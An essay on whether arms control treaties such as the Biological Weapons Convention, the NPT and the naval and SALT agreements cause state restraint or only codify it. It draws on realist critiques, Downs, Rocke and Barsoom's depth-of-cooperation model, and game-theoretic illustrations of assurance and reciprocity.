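# Do arms control treaties cause restraint or only codify it?

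## The question and the treaties it is asked about

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states promise not to build, test, keep or use certain weapons. They cover poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear arms, and most members keep most of their promises. This compliance does not by itself show that treaties cause restraint, since a government may sign a treaty because it no longer wants the weapon.

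The American biological weapons programme shows how hard it is to tell whether a treaty caused restraint or codified it. President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, which prints the treaty with a short history. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified that they complied with it. Nixon's decision came more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty and the certificates alone would give the false impression that the convention had disarmed the United States. The convention may still have contributed to restraint. Britain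 had tabled a draft ban in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement, and a later president might not have stood by that announcement without a treaty to back it.

*Restraint* means not building, testing, keeping or using a weapon or technology when a state could do so. A country with no means of making a nuclear bomb shows no restraint by lacking one, so a long list of members is weak evidence that a treaty restrains anybody. To *codify* is to put into a treaty a restraint that states had already chosen for their own reasons. The *counterfactual* is what a state would have done without the treaty.

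A treaty causes restraint to the extent that a state shows more restraint than it would have without the treaty. Nobody can observe what the state would have done, and comparing its conduct before and after joining can overstate or understate the treaty's effect. A state that disarms after joining might have disarmed anyway. A state that had already disarmed might have rearmed ten years later without the treaty, in which case the treaty codified its restraint at signature and caused it afterwards.

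People who negotiate these treaties also find the two hard to separate. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) held 21 interviews with negotiators, diplomats and other experts and reviewed ten arms control treaties. He finds it difficult to tell whether a treaty creates a norm (a shared expectation about how states behave) or helps to codify one, and he sees arguable examples of both. He chose the ten treaties partly for their ratifications and rates of compliance, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often treaties fail.

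### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, first signing it and later ratifying it. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, signing a treaty that requires ratification expresses only a willingness to continue the process. Ratification is the act by which the state consents to be bound. Governments use the time in between to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, which can take years. President Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972, the Senate approved it in December 1974, and President Ford signed the instrument of ratification in January 1975. A state that never signed can often join in a single step, called accession.

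A ratified treaty binds no state until it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for treaties, defines a *party* as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith. Its rules don't bind other states without their consent, unless those rules have also become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed a treaty.

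A party may leave the Biological Weapons Convention if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same test and notice period, according to *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* (Zee News). Leaving either treaty is easier than the solemn language suggests, because the departing state judges its own reasons. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires twelve months' notice.

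A *moratorium* is a halt that a state declares without any treaty obligation and can end at will. Nixon's renunciation had much the same legal status in its first years, since another announcement could have undone it. A typical arms control treaty differs in law only by requiring a state to give notice and state its reasons before it withdraws, and to honor its duty to the other parties until then. Much of the dispute is about whether this small legal difference changes what governments do.

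Treaties can also affect conduct before they enter into force. A state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For a treaty against nuclear tests, the clearest example would be a test explosion. Negotiating states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. Governments also prepare for rules they expect by passing laws, closing plants or building instruments to check compliance. France abstained when the UN General Assembly commended the text of the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. But it passed its own law against biological weapons the following June, though it may have wanted one anyway. Studies that measure a treaty's influence only from the day it enters into force will probably miss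 earlier effects.

### What the six treaties require

The oldest is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which followed the First World War, in which gas caused more than a million casualties. It bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes on its *Biological Weapons Convention* page that the protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so members could still develop and stockpile them. Most states now belong, though the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Many joined with a reservation, a statement limiting what a state accepts, and kept the right to retaliate in kind, so for them the ban amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first. The protocol provides for no inspectors, declarations of stocks or complaints procedure.

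The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as their radioactive debris stays within the testing state's borders. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty and more than a hundred states joined them, but France and China never did. The treaty has no inspection system. Each party watches the others with its own seismometers, air samplers and satellites, which is practical because explosions in the three forbidden environments are hard to hide.

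The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, gives its members unequal duties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons for the time being but must pursue disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire any. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The remaining nuclear-armed countries are not parties, as the London policy institute Chatham House notes in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). They are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, although lawyers still argue over whether North Korea's withdrawal, announced in 2003, took effect. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards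 from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors audit nuclear material and look for signs that any has been used for weapons. The agency cannot punish a state, but it can refer one to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) goes further than the Geneva Protocol, because it forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the weapons. Members had to destroy existing stocks, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty taking effect. The ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful ends, so a laboratory may lawfully hold a dangerous pathogen for vaccine research, and an outsider may struggle to tell permitted work from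 forbidden work. Membership is nearly universal. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) counts 189 parties, while the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counts 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Egypt, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Israel has done neither.

Checks on compliance with the BWC are weak. No international organisation implements the treaty, and its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, was approved for a staff of only four in 2022. Parties agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence programmes. A record 113 of them reported on their activities in 2024, but two in five did not. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto an investigation (Arms Control Association,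 *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*). Since 2023 a working group of the parties has been discussing stronger measures, including verification (the inspections, declarations and sensors by which parties check one another's compliance). It had not finished by late 2026. CBW Events (2026), which reports on these meetings, listed a further session for December and a review conference for 2027.

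The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the verification system that the BWC lacks. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy what they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, administers it. Members declare their stocks and production plants and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit factories in the civilian chemical industry, and a party may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The convention has 193 parties, a number TASS repeated in November 2026 in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Arms Control Association lists Israel as having signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as having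 neither signed nor ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, where the 1963 treaty still allowed them. It is not yet in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of those have not ratified it or have revoked their ratification, although 179 states in all have ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The ratifying states will not legally be parties until the treaty enters into force, though news reports often call them that. A preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions in the ground, the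 sea and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles, so only on-site inspections must wait for entry into force.

### Why the answer matters

Governments and international bodies regularly credit these treaties with results. UNODA writes that the BWC "has established a strong norm against biological weapons". The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties of the OPCW*, delivered in November 2026, says that the CWC helped to rid the world of entire declared stockpiles. Both are counterfactual claims, true only if, without the treaties, the norm would have been weaker and some of the stockpiles would still exist.

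People with limited money and diplomatic time use such claims to decide what to do first. If treaties change what states do, they should start with the treaty itself by drafting the text, designing inspections and campaigning for ratification. If states sign only what they already want, that work will go unused until their wants change, so the first task is to change them. This could involve showing generals that a weapon has little military use, easing the rivalry that makes it attractive, or turning the public against it.

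Bennett takes a position between these. He thinks arms control is driven by interests and needs favourable geopolitical circumstances, but he also urges governments to prepare definitions and verification methods years or decades ahead, because the political opening may be brief. But his advice is about how to get a treaty made, and a treaty that governments negotiate at exactly the right moment may be the one that requires the least of them.

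The choice arises for old treaties as well. In 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal that November. If membership keeps Iran from building a bomb, other governments have reason to make large concessions to keep it in the treaty. If Iran's conduct depends on its security and its enemies, and would be the same outside the treaty, those concessions would do more good if they addressed these causes directly.

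## The argument that states sign only what they would have done anyway

Scholars who doubt that treaties restrain states usually start from realism, which explains what states do by their power and their fear of one another. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that no authority stands above states, that each has some means of attacking the others and cannot be sure what they intend, and that each puts its own survival first. A government in this position worries that a rival will gain more from an agreement and could turn the difference into military strength. It also worries about cheating, which is more dangerous with weapons than with trade because a secret build-up can shift the balance of power fast enough to decide a war.

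In Mearsheimer's account, states still make agreements, but these roughly match the distribution of power and address each side's fear that the other will cheat. His example is the arms control agreements between the Cold War superpowers. If two rivals each have 1,000 missiles and neither can afford more, a treaty capping both at 1,000 is easy to sign and keep, but it changes almost nothing. Mearsheimer writes that realists believe international institutions (the rules that states negotiate for cooperating and competing) have "no independent effect on state behavior". He concludes, slightly more mildly, that institutions have minimal influence.

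Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, asked why governments would keep expanding institutions that hardly matter. Mearsheimer's answer is that American policymakers dislike realism and so deceive themselves. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with the large role of realist ideas in policy debates. A realist could more plausibly answer that governments value treaties that favour them. Between the world wars, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States and Britain imposed a 10-to-6 ratio in naval strength on Japan. But a treaty gives one side an advantage only if it restrains the other from building what it otherwise would have. To maintain that institutions hardly matter, Mearsheimer would have to show that Japan would have ended up near the 10-to-6 ratio anyway.

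In *House of Cards*, the strategist Colin Gray (1992) argued that arms control fails exactly where it would be useful. He studied the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear arms talks from 1969 onwards, and concluded that they had reflected the state of international relations without influencing it. States that fear each other want limits on each other's weapons, but the same fear stops them from accepting limits on their own. Once the fear has gone, they can agree easily but have little reason to. Gray therefore called arms control "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase he borrowed from the columnist George Will. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, points out in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms control treaty with Britain or France. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne 2020) adds that American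 attempts to shape Moscow's nuclear forces by treaty largely failed until the Soviet Union collapsed, and again once relations soured.

Gray's claim is hard to reconcile with treaties that enemies signed and kept. Washington and Moscow signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Because they were able to agree, Gray has to call that treaty unimportant. If his only reason is that they agreed, no treaty could ever count as evidence against his claim. He needs a measure of importance that doesn't depend on whether states signed.

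Richard Betts, an American political scientist, made a narrower claim about the NPT. He thinks the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation and not a cause, and that most governments that joined it had little or no intention of building a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although dozens could build them. A treaty *screens* when it sorts willing states from unwilling ones, and *constrains* when it changes what its members do. A treaty that only screened would still have an excellent record among its members, because the states that wanted the weapon would stay outside, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. The members might be abstaining for other reasons.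 Both superpowers, for instance, had strong incentives to keep their allies from getting the bomb, as New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes.

But screening cannot explain every member. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all joined and then, according to CSIS, secretly pursued forbidden work. Inspectors helped expose the Iranian and North Korean programmes. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first nuclear test in 2006, which suggests that it found membership an obstacle. In Iraq, however, inspectors missed a programme that may have been less than a year from a test when the 1991 war over Kuwait interrupted it. Betts is therefore probably right about most members but wrong about the few that other governments worried about. Statistical studies of the treaty have reached varied results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear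 Proliferation*.

### The orchestra that plays easy music

Betts's argument is about which states join a treaty, whereas Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, examined the terms states write into one. They were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties although few treaties punish violators. These scholars concluded that punishment matters little and that governments should manage compliance problems instead.

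Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose their own programmes, and one that has hardly rehearsed will play Haydn rather than Mahler, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts from the number of mistakes without accounting for the difficulty of the music.

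States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a text that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may mean that states will keep any promise they make, or that they promise only what is easy. Telling these apart requires a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues propose the *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done.

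A treaty's depth is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise, which can differ from the number of weapons the treaty removes. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and plans to build 500 more. A treaty that freezes it at 1,000 has a depth of 500, although the state scraps nothing. If the same state already plans to retire 400 missiles, a treaty that makes it retire 300 has no depth. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what a state would have done by using its position at signature or the trend in the years before, though they admit that both estimates are crude. Depth also describes only what a treaty requires, so a deep treaty causes no restraint if everyone ignores it.

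Depth gives Gray the measure of importance he lacked, since a shallow treaty is unimportant in his sense. It also makes his claim testable, because a deep treaty that hostile states kept would be evidence against it.

### Why deeper treaties need stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to explain why deep treaties should be rare. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100 percent. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if it keeps its own tariff high while the other cuts. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so each threatens to suspend the treaty for some number of periods if the other cheats.

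The model's discount factor is 0.95, so a country values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit today. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent then needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent, because each country would gain more by cheating now than it could lose in all later periods. These figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, so they don't apply to missiles. The general pattern, that deeper treaties need more punishment until no punishment is enough, depends less on those choices.

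As a treaty requires deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A country that makes a small cut from its preferred tariff loses almost nothing, so it would gain almost nothing by secretly undoing the cut. Each further cut hurts more. With the simple payoffs that Downs and colleagues give in their appendix, doubling a small cut roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation.

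The same reasoning applies to any bargain that states repeat. Let R be what a state gets in each period when both sides comply, T what it gets in the period when it cheats and the other side complies, and P what it gets in each period of punishment. With a discount factor δ and a punishment of n periods, the state will comply if

T − R ≤ (R − P) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the later loss. When δ is 0.95, the sum in the last bracket is 0.95 for one period of punishment and about 1.85 for two, and it never exceeds 19 however long the punishment lasts. With this δ, a treaty will therefore fail if the gain from cheating is more than 19 times the benefit of one period of compliance.

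Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and each side gains one point a year for every ten missiles that each scraps. A side that secretly keeps ten of the missiles it agreed to scrap gains little while its rival still has 90, but secretly keeping 80 when its rival has only 20 might win it a war. Let the gain from cheating be 2.5 points for a cut of ten missiles and rise with the square of the cut.

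| Missiles each side scraps | Yearly benefit of compliance (R − P) | One-time gain from cheating (T − R) | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 years |
| 40 | 4 | 40 | 15 years |
| 80 | 8 | 160 | None is enough, since the greatest possible loss is 152 |

Punishment means that the victim rearms and both sides lose the treaty's benefits. A threat to punish for three years is probably credible. A threat to punish for fifteen years depends on future governments to carry it out, and doing so hurts the punisher as much as the cheat. Inspections help because they shorten the time a cheat can profit before its rival reacts, which lowers T.

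The model assumes that each side wants to cheat. If two states would each rather not have a weapon, whatever the other does, they can agree to give it up entirely without needing punishment to enforce the agreement. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists suppose. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they complain that governments know little about how to cause such changes.

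### How deep the American treaties went

Downs and colleagues then reviewed the arms agreements that the United States had made since 1945, and found little depth in the two main products of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Both could add missiles on submarines. The agreement also did not limit MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target.

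SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers or bombers but let the number of intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that the total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, could rise by 50 to 70 percent.

A treaty that permits a rise in weapons may still restrain states if the rise would otherwise have been larger. Stronger evidence that states sign only what they would have done anyway comes from the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the SALT II limits and the weapons both sides were already planning. Even this leaves some doubt, because military planners who expect a treaty may trim their plans to fit it, or inflate them to have something to bargain away.

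The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, is harder to judge. Trachtenberg counts it as a failure because the Soviet Union afterwards carried out its greatest build-up of missiles for attacking American forces. But the treaty limited defences, so the build-up shows that it failed to calm the wider competition and is weak evidence about whether it restrained defences. The Stimson Center's account of the American side provides better evidence for codification. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger disliked strict limits on missile defence but accepted them because of domestic politics, high costs and technical problems. These obstacles might have kept American defences small without any treaty.

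Downs and colleagues find similar results outside arms control. Most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol against them. In world trade, states accepted steadily deeper commitments, but they also accepted stronger punishment. An accused state could veto retaliation against itself under the old trade rules, whereas under the World Trade Organization retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

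Downs and colleagues acknowledge that three treaties from the end of the Cold War don't fit this pattern. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990 sharply reduced conventional forces. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. All three were large departures from existing forces and earlier trends, and none provided for enforcement.

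They reply that the usual estimates of depth are unreliable here, because both describe a Soviet political system that no longer exists. They write that nobody would measure NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's conduct during the war with its conduct afterwards. This is a fair warning about measurement, but the dates weaken it. Governments signed all three treaties before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the INF Treaty four years before. The collapse cannot explain the signatures, though Mikhail Gorbachev's earlier change of policy might. He may have wanted fewer missiles anyway. It is harder to believe that he would have scrapped a whole class of them while the American ones stayed in Europe, or that Washington would have removed its own without getting anything in return. The INF Treaty, which the United States left much later over Russian violations, therefore looks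 like a deep treaty that can test the argument. If every deep treaty is taken as proof that governments had already changed their minds, the argument becomes as hard to refute as Gray's.

### Treaties that states break

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was deep, and it did not result from the collapse of a signatory. It limited the battleships of the leading naval powers and the bases they could fortify in the Pacific. According to Downs and colleagues, scholars of arms control agree that it was the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues also list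 the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, but it is a poor example because its construction began in 1937, after Japan's withdrawal from the treaty had taken effect.

This record supports the link between depth and punishment. Downs and colleagues rely on the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

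But the record also counts against the idea that states agree only to what they would have done anyway, because a navy has no reason to understate a ship's weight if the treaty allows every ship it wants. Compliance and restraint don't always go together. States can comply fully with a shallow treaty without being restrained by it, and a navy that cheats on the size of its cruisers may still have fewer battleships than it would have built without a treaty.

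Chayes and Chayes would explain many such breaches differently. They argue that governments seldom set out to defy a treaty, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that governments cannot control. They consider sanctions costly and unsuited to these causes. They recommend clearer ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness, which deters even deliberate cheating because a state that cheats can expect to be caught.

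Some of the Washington treaty's troubles fit this account. The text never defined "naval base" or "fortification", so whether Japan's building on its Pacific islands violated the treaty was partly a matter of interpretation, though understating a cruiser's tonnage was not. Downs and colleagues also doubt that openness works unless violations are punished. The American strategist Fred Iklé had made the same point in 1961, writing that detection is not enough because what happens afterward decides whether the violator gains.

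Oil pollution at sea offers a rare before-and-after comparison. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required them to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Both sides can cite the case, because the new rules made violations easier to see as well as more expensive. It is also a poor guide to arms control, since nobody can detain a nuclear-armed state the way a port can detain a tanker.

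Deliberate breaches are easier to find among arms treaties. In Trachtenberg's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the record of a symposium, the former White House official Susan Koch reviews four: Germany's after the First World War, Iraq's after 1991, North Korea's from 1992 to 2009, and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Only the last case ended well. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it and dismantled enough of the radar to disable it. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the rules than others cared about enforcing them.

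Koch studied known violators, so her cases cannot show how common deliberate cheating is. Germany and Iraq are also unusual because victorious enemies imposed their obligations. Neither country could hold out for terms that suited it, and both broke terms far stricter than they would have accepted freely.

Chayes and Chayes may still be right about ordinary breaches. But their account explains why states fall short of their promises, and leaves open whether states that keep them would have behaved differently without a treaty. A breach caused by incapacity is even some evidence of a treaty's depth, because a government that runs out of money while destroying its weapons has probably promised to do more than it would have done on its own.

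## How a legal commitment could change what states do later

Gray and Betts tend to infer that a government willing to sign a treaty would have held back anyway. But what a government does without a treaty often depends on what it expects its rival to do. Two states can both prefer not to build a weapon and still build it because neither trusts the other. And even if a government intends to keep its promise, its successors may not.

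The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained the problem of trust in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that a state which makes itself safer tends to make others less safe. Jervis used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to illustrate the result. Hunters who work together to trap a stag will all eat well, but one who suspects that the others will run off after a hare is better off catching a hare himself. States can likewise end up worse off than necessary, even if all of them would be happy to leave things as they are.

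### Two states that both prefer restraint

Suppose that states A and B can each build a new weapon or hold back. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and it gives each a payoff of 4. Unlike the countries in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, neither would gain by cheating on a partner that complies, because its payoff would fall to 3. The only danger is holding back while the other state builds, which gives a payoff of 0.

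Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A then expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from building, so it will hold back only if p is at least two-thirds. If each state puts the probability at 60 percent, each expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from building, so both build and both end up with 2. If a treaty raises the probability to 90 percent, each expects 3.6 from holding back and 2.9 from building, so both hold back.

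The treaty in this example has not changed what either government wants, but without it both would have built the weapon. A historian who found in the archives that both had favoured restraint all along might wrongly conclude that the treaty merely codified their wishes. The treaty is also deep in the sense of Downs and colleagues, although it needs no punishment to sustain it. Prior willingness makes a treaty redundant only if each state was willing to hold back alone. President Nixon seems to have been willing to do that when he renounced biological weapons, since his decision did not depend on a Soviet promise. Many governments are probably willing to hold back only if their rivals do too.

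It is less clear why a signature would make anyone more confident, since a state that has already decided to build would sign too. It still does better if the other holds back (3 instead of 2). Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other with costly signals, provided that trustworthy states will run greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A state could send such a signal by scrapping its stockpile before the other side scraps its own, or by admitting foreign inspectors.

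Inspection can also help without changing anybody's expectations. If it revealed B's programme early enough for A to catch up, A would end up with 1.5 instead of nothing. Holding back would then be the better choice whenever p is at least one-third. At the original 60 percent, holding back would be worth 3.0, compared with 2.6 for building.

The example works only if both states prefer mutual restraint. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasts two dangers. A peaceful state may strike first because it expects an attack, in which case reassurance prevents a war. But reassurance can also encourage an aggressor, as Britain's conciliation of Germany did in the 1930s. Much of the disagreement about arms control is about which danger a particular rival presents, and that can't be determined from a treaty's text.

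### Information that makes restraint safe

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known account of how institutions supply assurance. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he asked why self-interested governments would want shared rules that no higher authority can enforce, and he drew his answer from the economics of market failure. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may buy neither, even though an honest sale would have benefited both buyer and seller. Governments face similar problems. A partner may know more than they do, may lie, or may promise something in good times that it cannot deliver in bad ones. Governments therefore need to know what a partner intends and whether it would keep the agreement when that became inconvenient, as well as how many weapons it has.

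An arms control treaty can give governments some of the information they need about their rivals. The text defines what counts as a violation, so governments argue less about which activities are innocent. Declarations and inspections then show whether other states are complying. Keohane and Martin add that states without such information must plan for the worst and give up benefits to avoid disaster. With better information, a government can cancel a weapon it wanted only as insurance. If treaties work this way, intelligence estimates of a rival should become less alarming once inspections begin, weapons programmes should then shrink, and restraint should weaken if the inspectors leave.

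The amount of information states want from a treaty varies. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. She argues that governments turn to them when political upheaval in another country makes its intentions uncertain. Two states that trust each other can limit their arms informally and save the cost of monitoring. If one becomes unpredictable, the other will want a written agreement with light reporting as a hedge. Two states that expect each other to cheat will sign nothing. If one begins to change, the other may risk a treaty, but only with intrusive monitoring. Her opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

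Vaynman assumes that states can gain from arms control. But if she is right about when they sign, a treaty's monitoring clauses offer some evidence of its effect. Light reporting requirements suggest that the parties were already restraining themselves, so the treaty codified their restraint at first and could cause it only later, if relations worsened. Intrusive inspections suggest that the parties would have kept arming without the treaty.

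### Reciprocity and reputation

In the model of Downs and colleagues, the threat is reciprocity, meaning that a state that cheats will lose the other's restraint. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that reciprocity requires states to be able to tell cooperation from defection. Without an agreed definition of a breach, one government may retaliate against something the other thought harmless, and the other may retaliate in turn.

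Keohane adds that a state gains less from deception when a relationship covers many issues, because the victim can respond on any of them. In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) describes such links in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which American and Soviet officials tied informally to the future of Berlin. West Germany would have less reason to seek nuclear weapons if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and seeking them would risk West Berlin's safety. A link like this strengthens a treaty but makes its separate effect harder to measure, since the wider bargain might have restrained West Germany without a test ban.

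A state that breaks a treaty also risks its reputation with governments that the breach did not harm. Keohane compares this to banking, where lenders want to know a borrower's character as well as its finances. New partners should refuse to sign with a state that has a record of broken treaties, or insist on stricter terms. This effect is hard to observe because negotiators have many reasons to refuse a deal. Reciprocity is easier to observe because a breach is followed by a response in kind.

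That response may never come. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If so, the threat behind reciprocity is weak. But the institute's objection to this one-sided restraint also implies that treaties restrain the United States even when its rivals cheat, which contradicts the view that states do only what they would have done anyway.

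### Laws and agencies that outlast a government

A treaty can also create obstacles within a state to acquiring a weapon later. The government that ratifies it passes a law against the weapon, closes the programme and assigns officials to report on compliance, and the scientists find other jobs. Ten years later, a new leader who wants the weapon must repeal the law, persuade a legislature to fund the programme and overrule the compliance officials. The leader may still succeed, but it will take longer and more people will know. Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, made the best-known argument of this kind, about human rights treaties, which citizens can cite in court and use in campaigns against their own government.

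Related research supports parts of the argument. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, which compares the United States and Japan, finds that domestic politics may hold leaders to an agreement even when nothing abroad compels them to keep it. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz, in an article collected in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), finds that military alliances between democracies have lasted longer than other alliances. However, this may be because democracies have had more enemies in common.

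The argument probably applies only in part to weapons. A prisoner beaten by the police can sue, but few citizens would know about a secret weapons laboratory, let alone have a right to challenge it. Courts and legislatures also constrain leaders much less in a dictatorship. Domestic politics can even encourage states to keep competing, and ratification of the 1963 test ban came with a promise to do so. According to Cameron, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the ban might increase the country's nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed.

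The best evidence for this mechanism would be a later government that wanted the weapon but gave up, or lost years, because of laws and offices the treaty had created. If treaties only codify what states already want, states should return to the weapon soon after they want it again.
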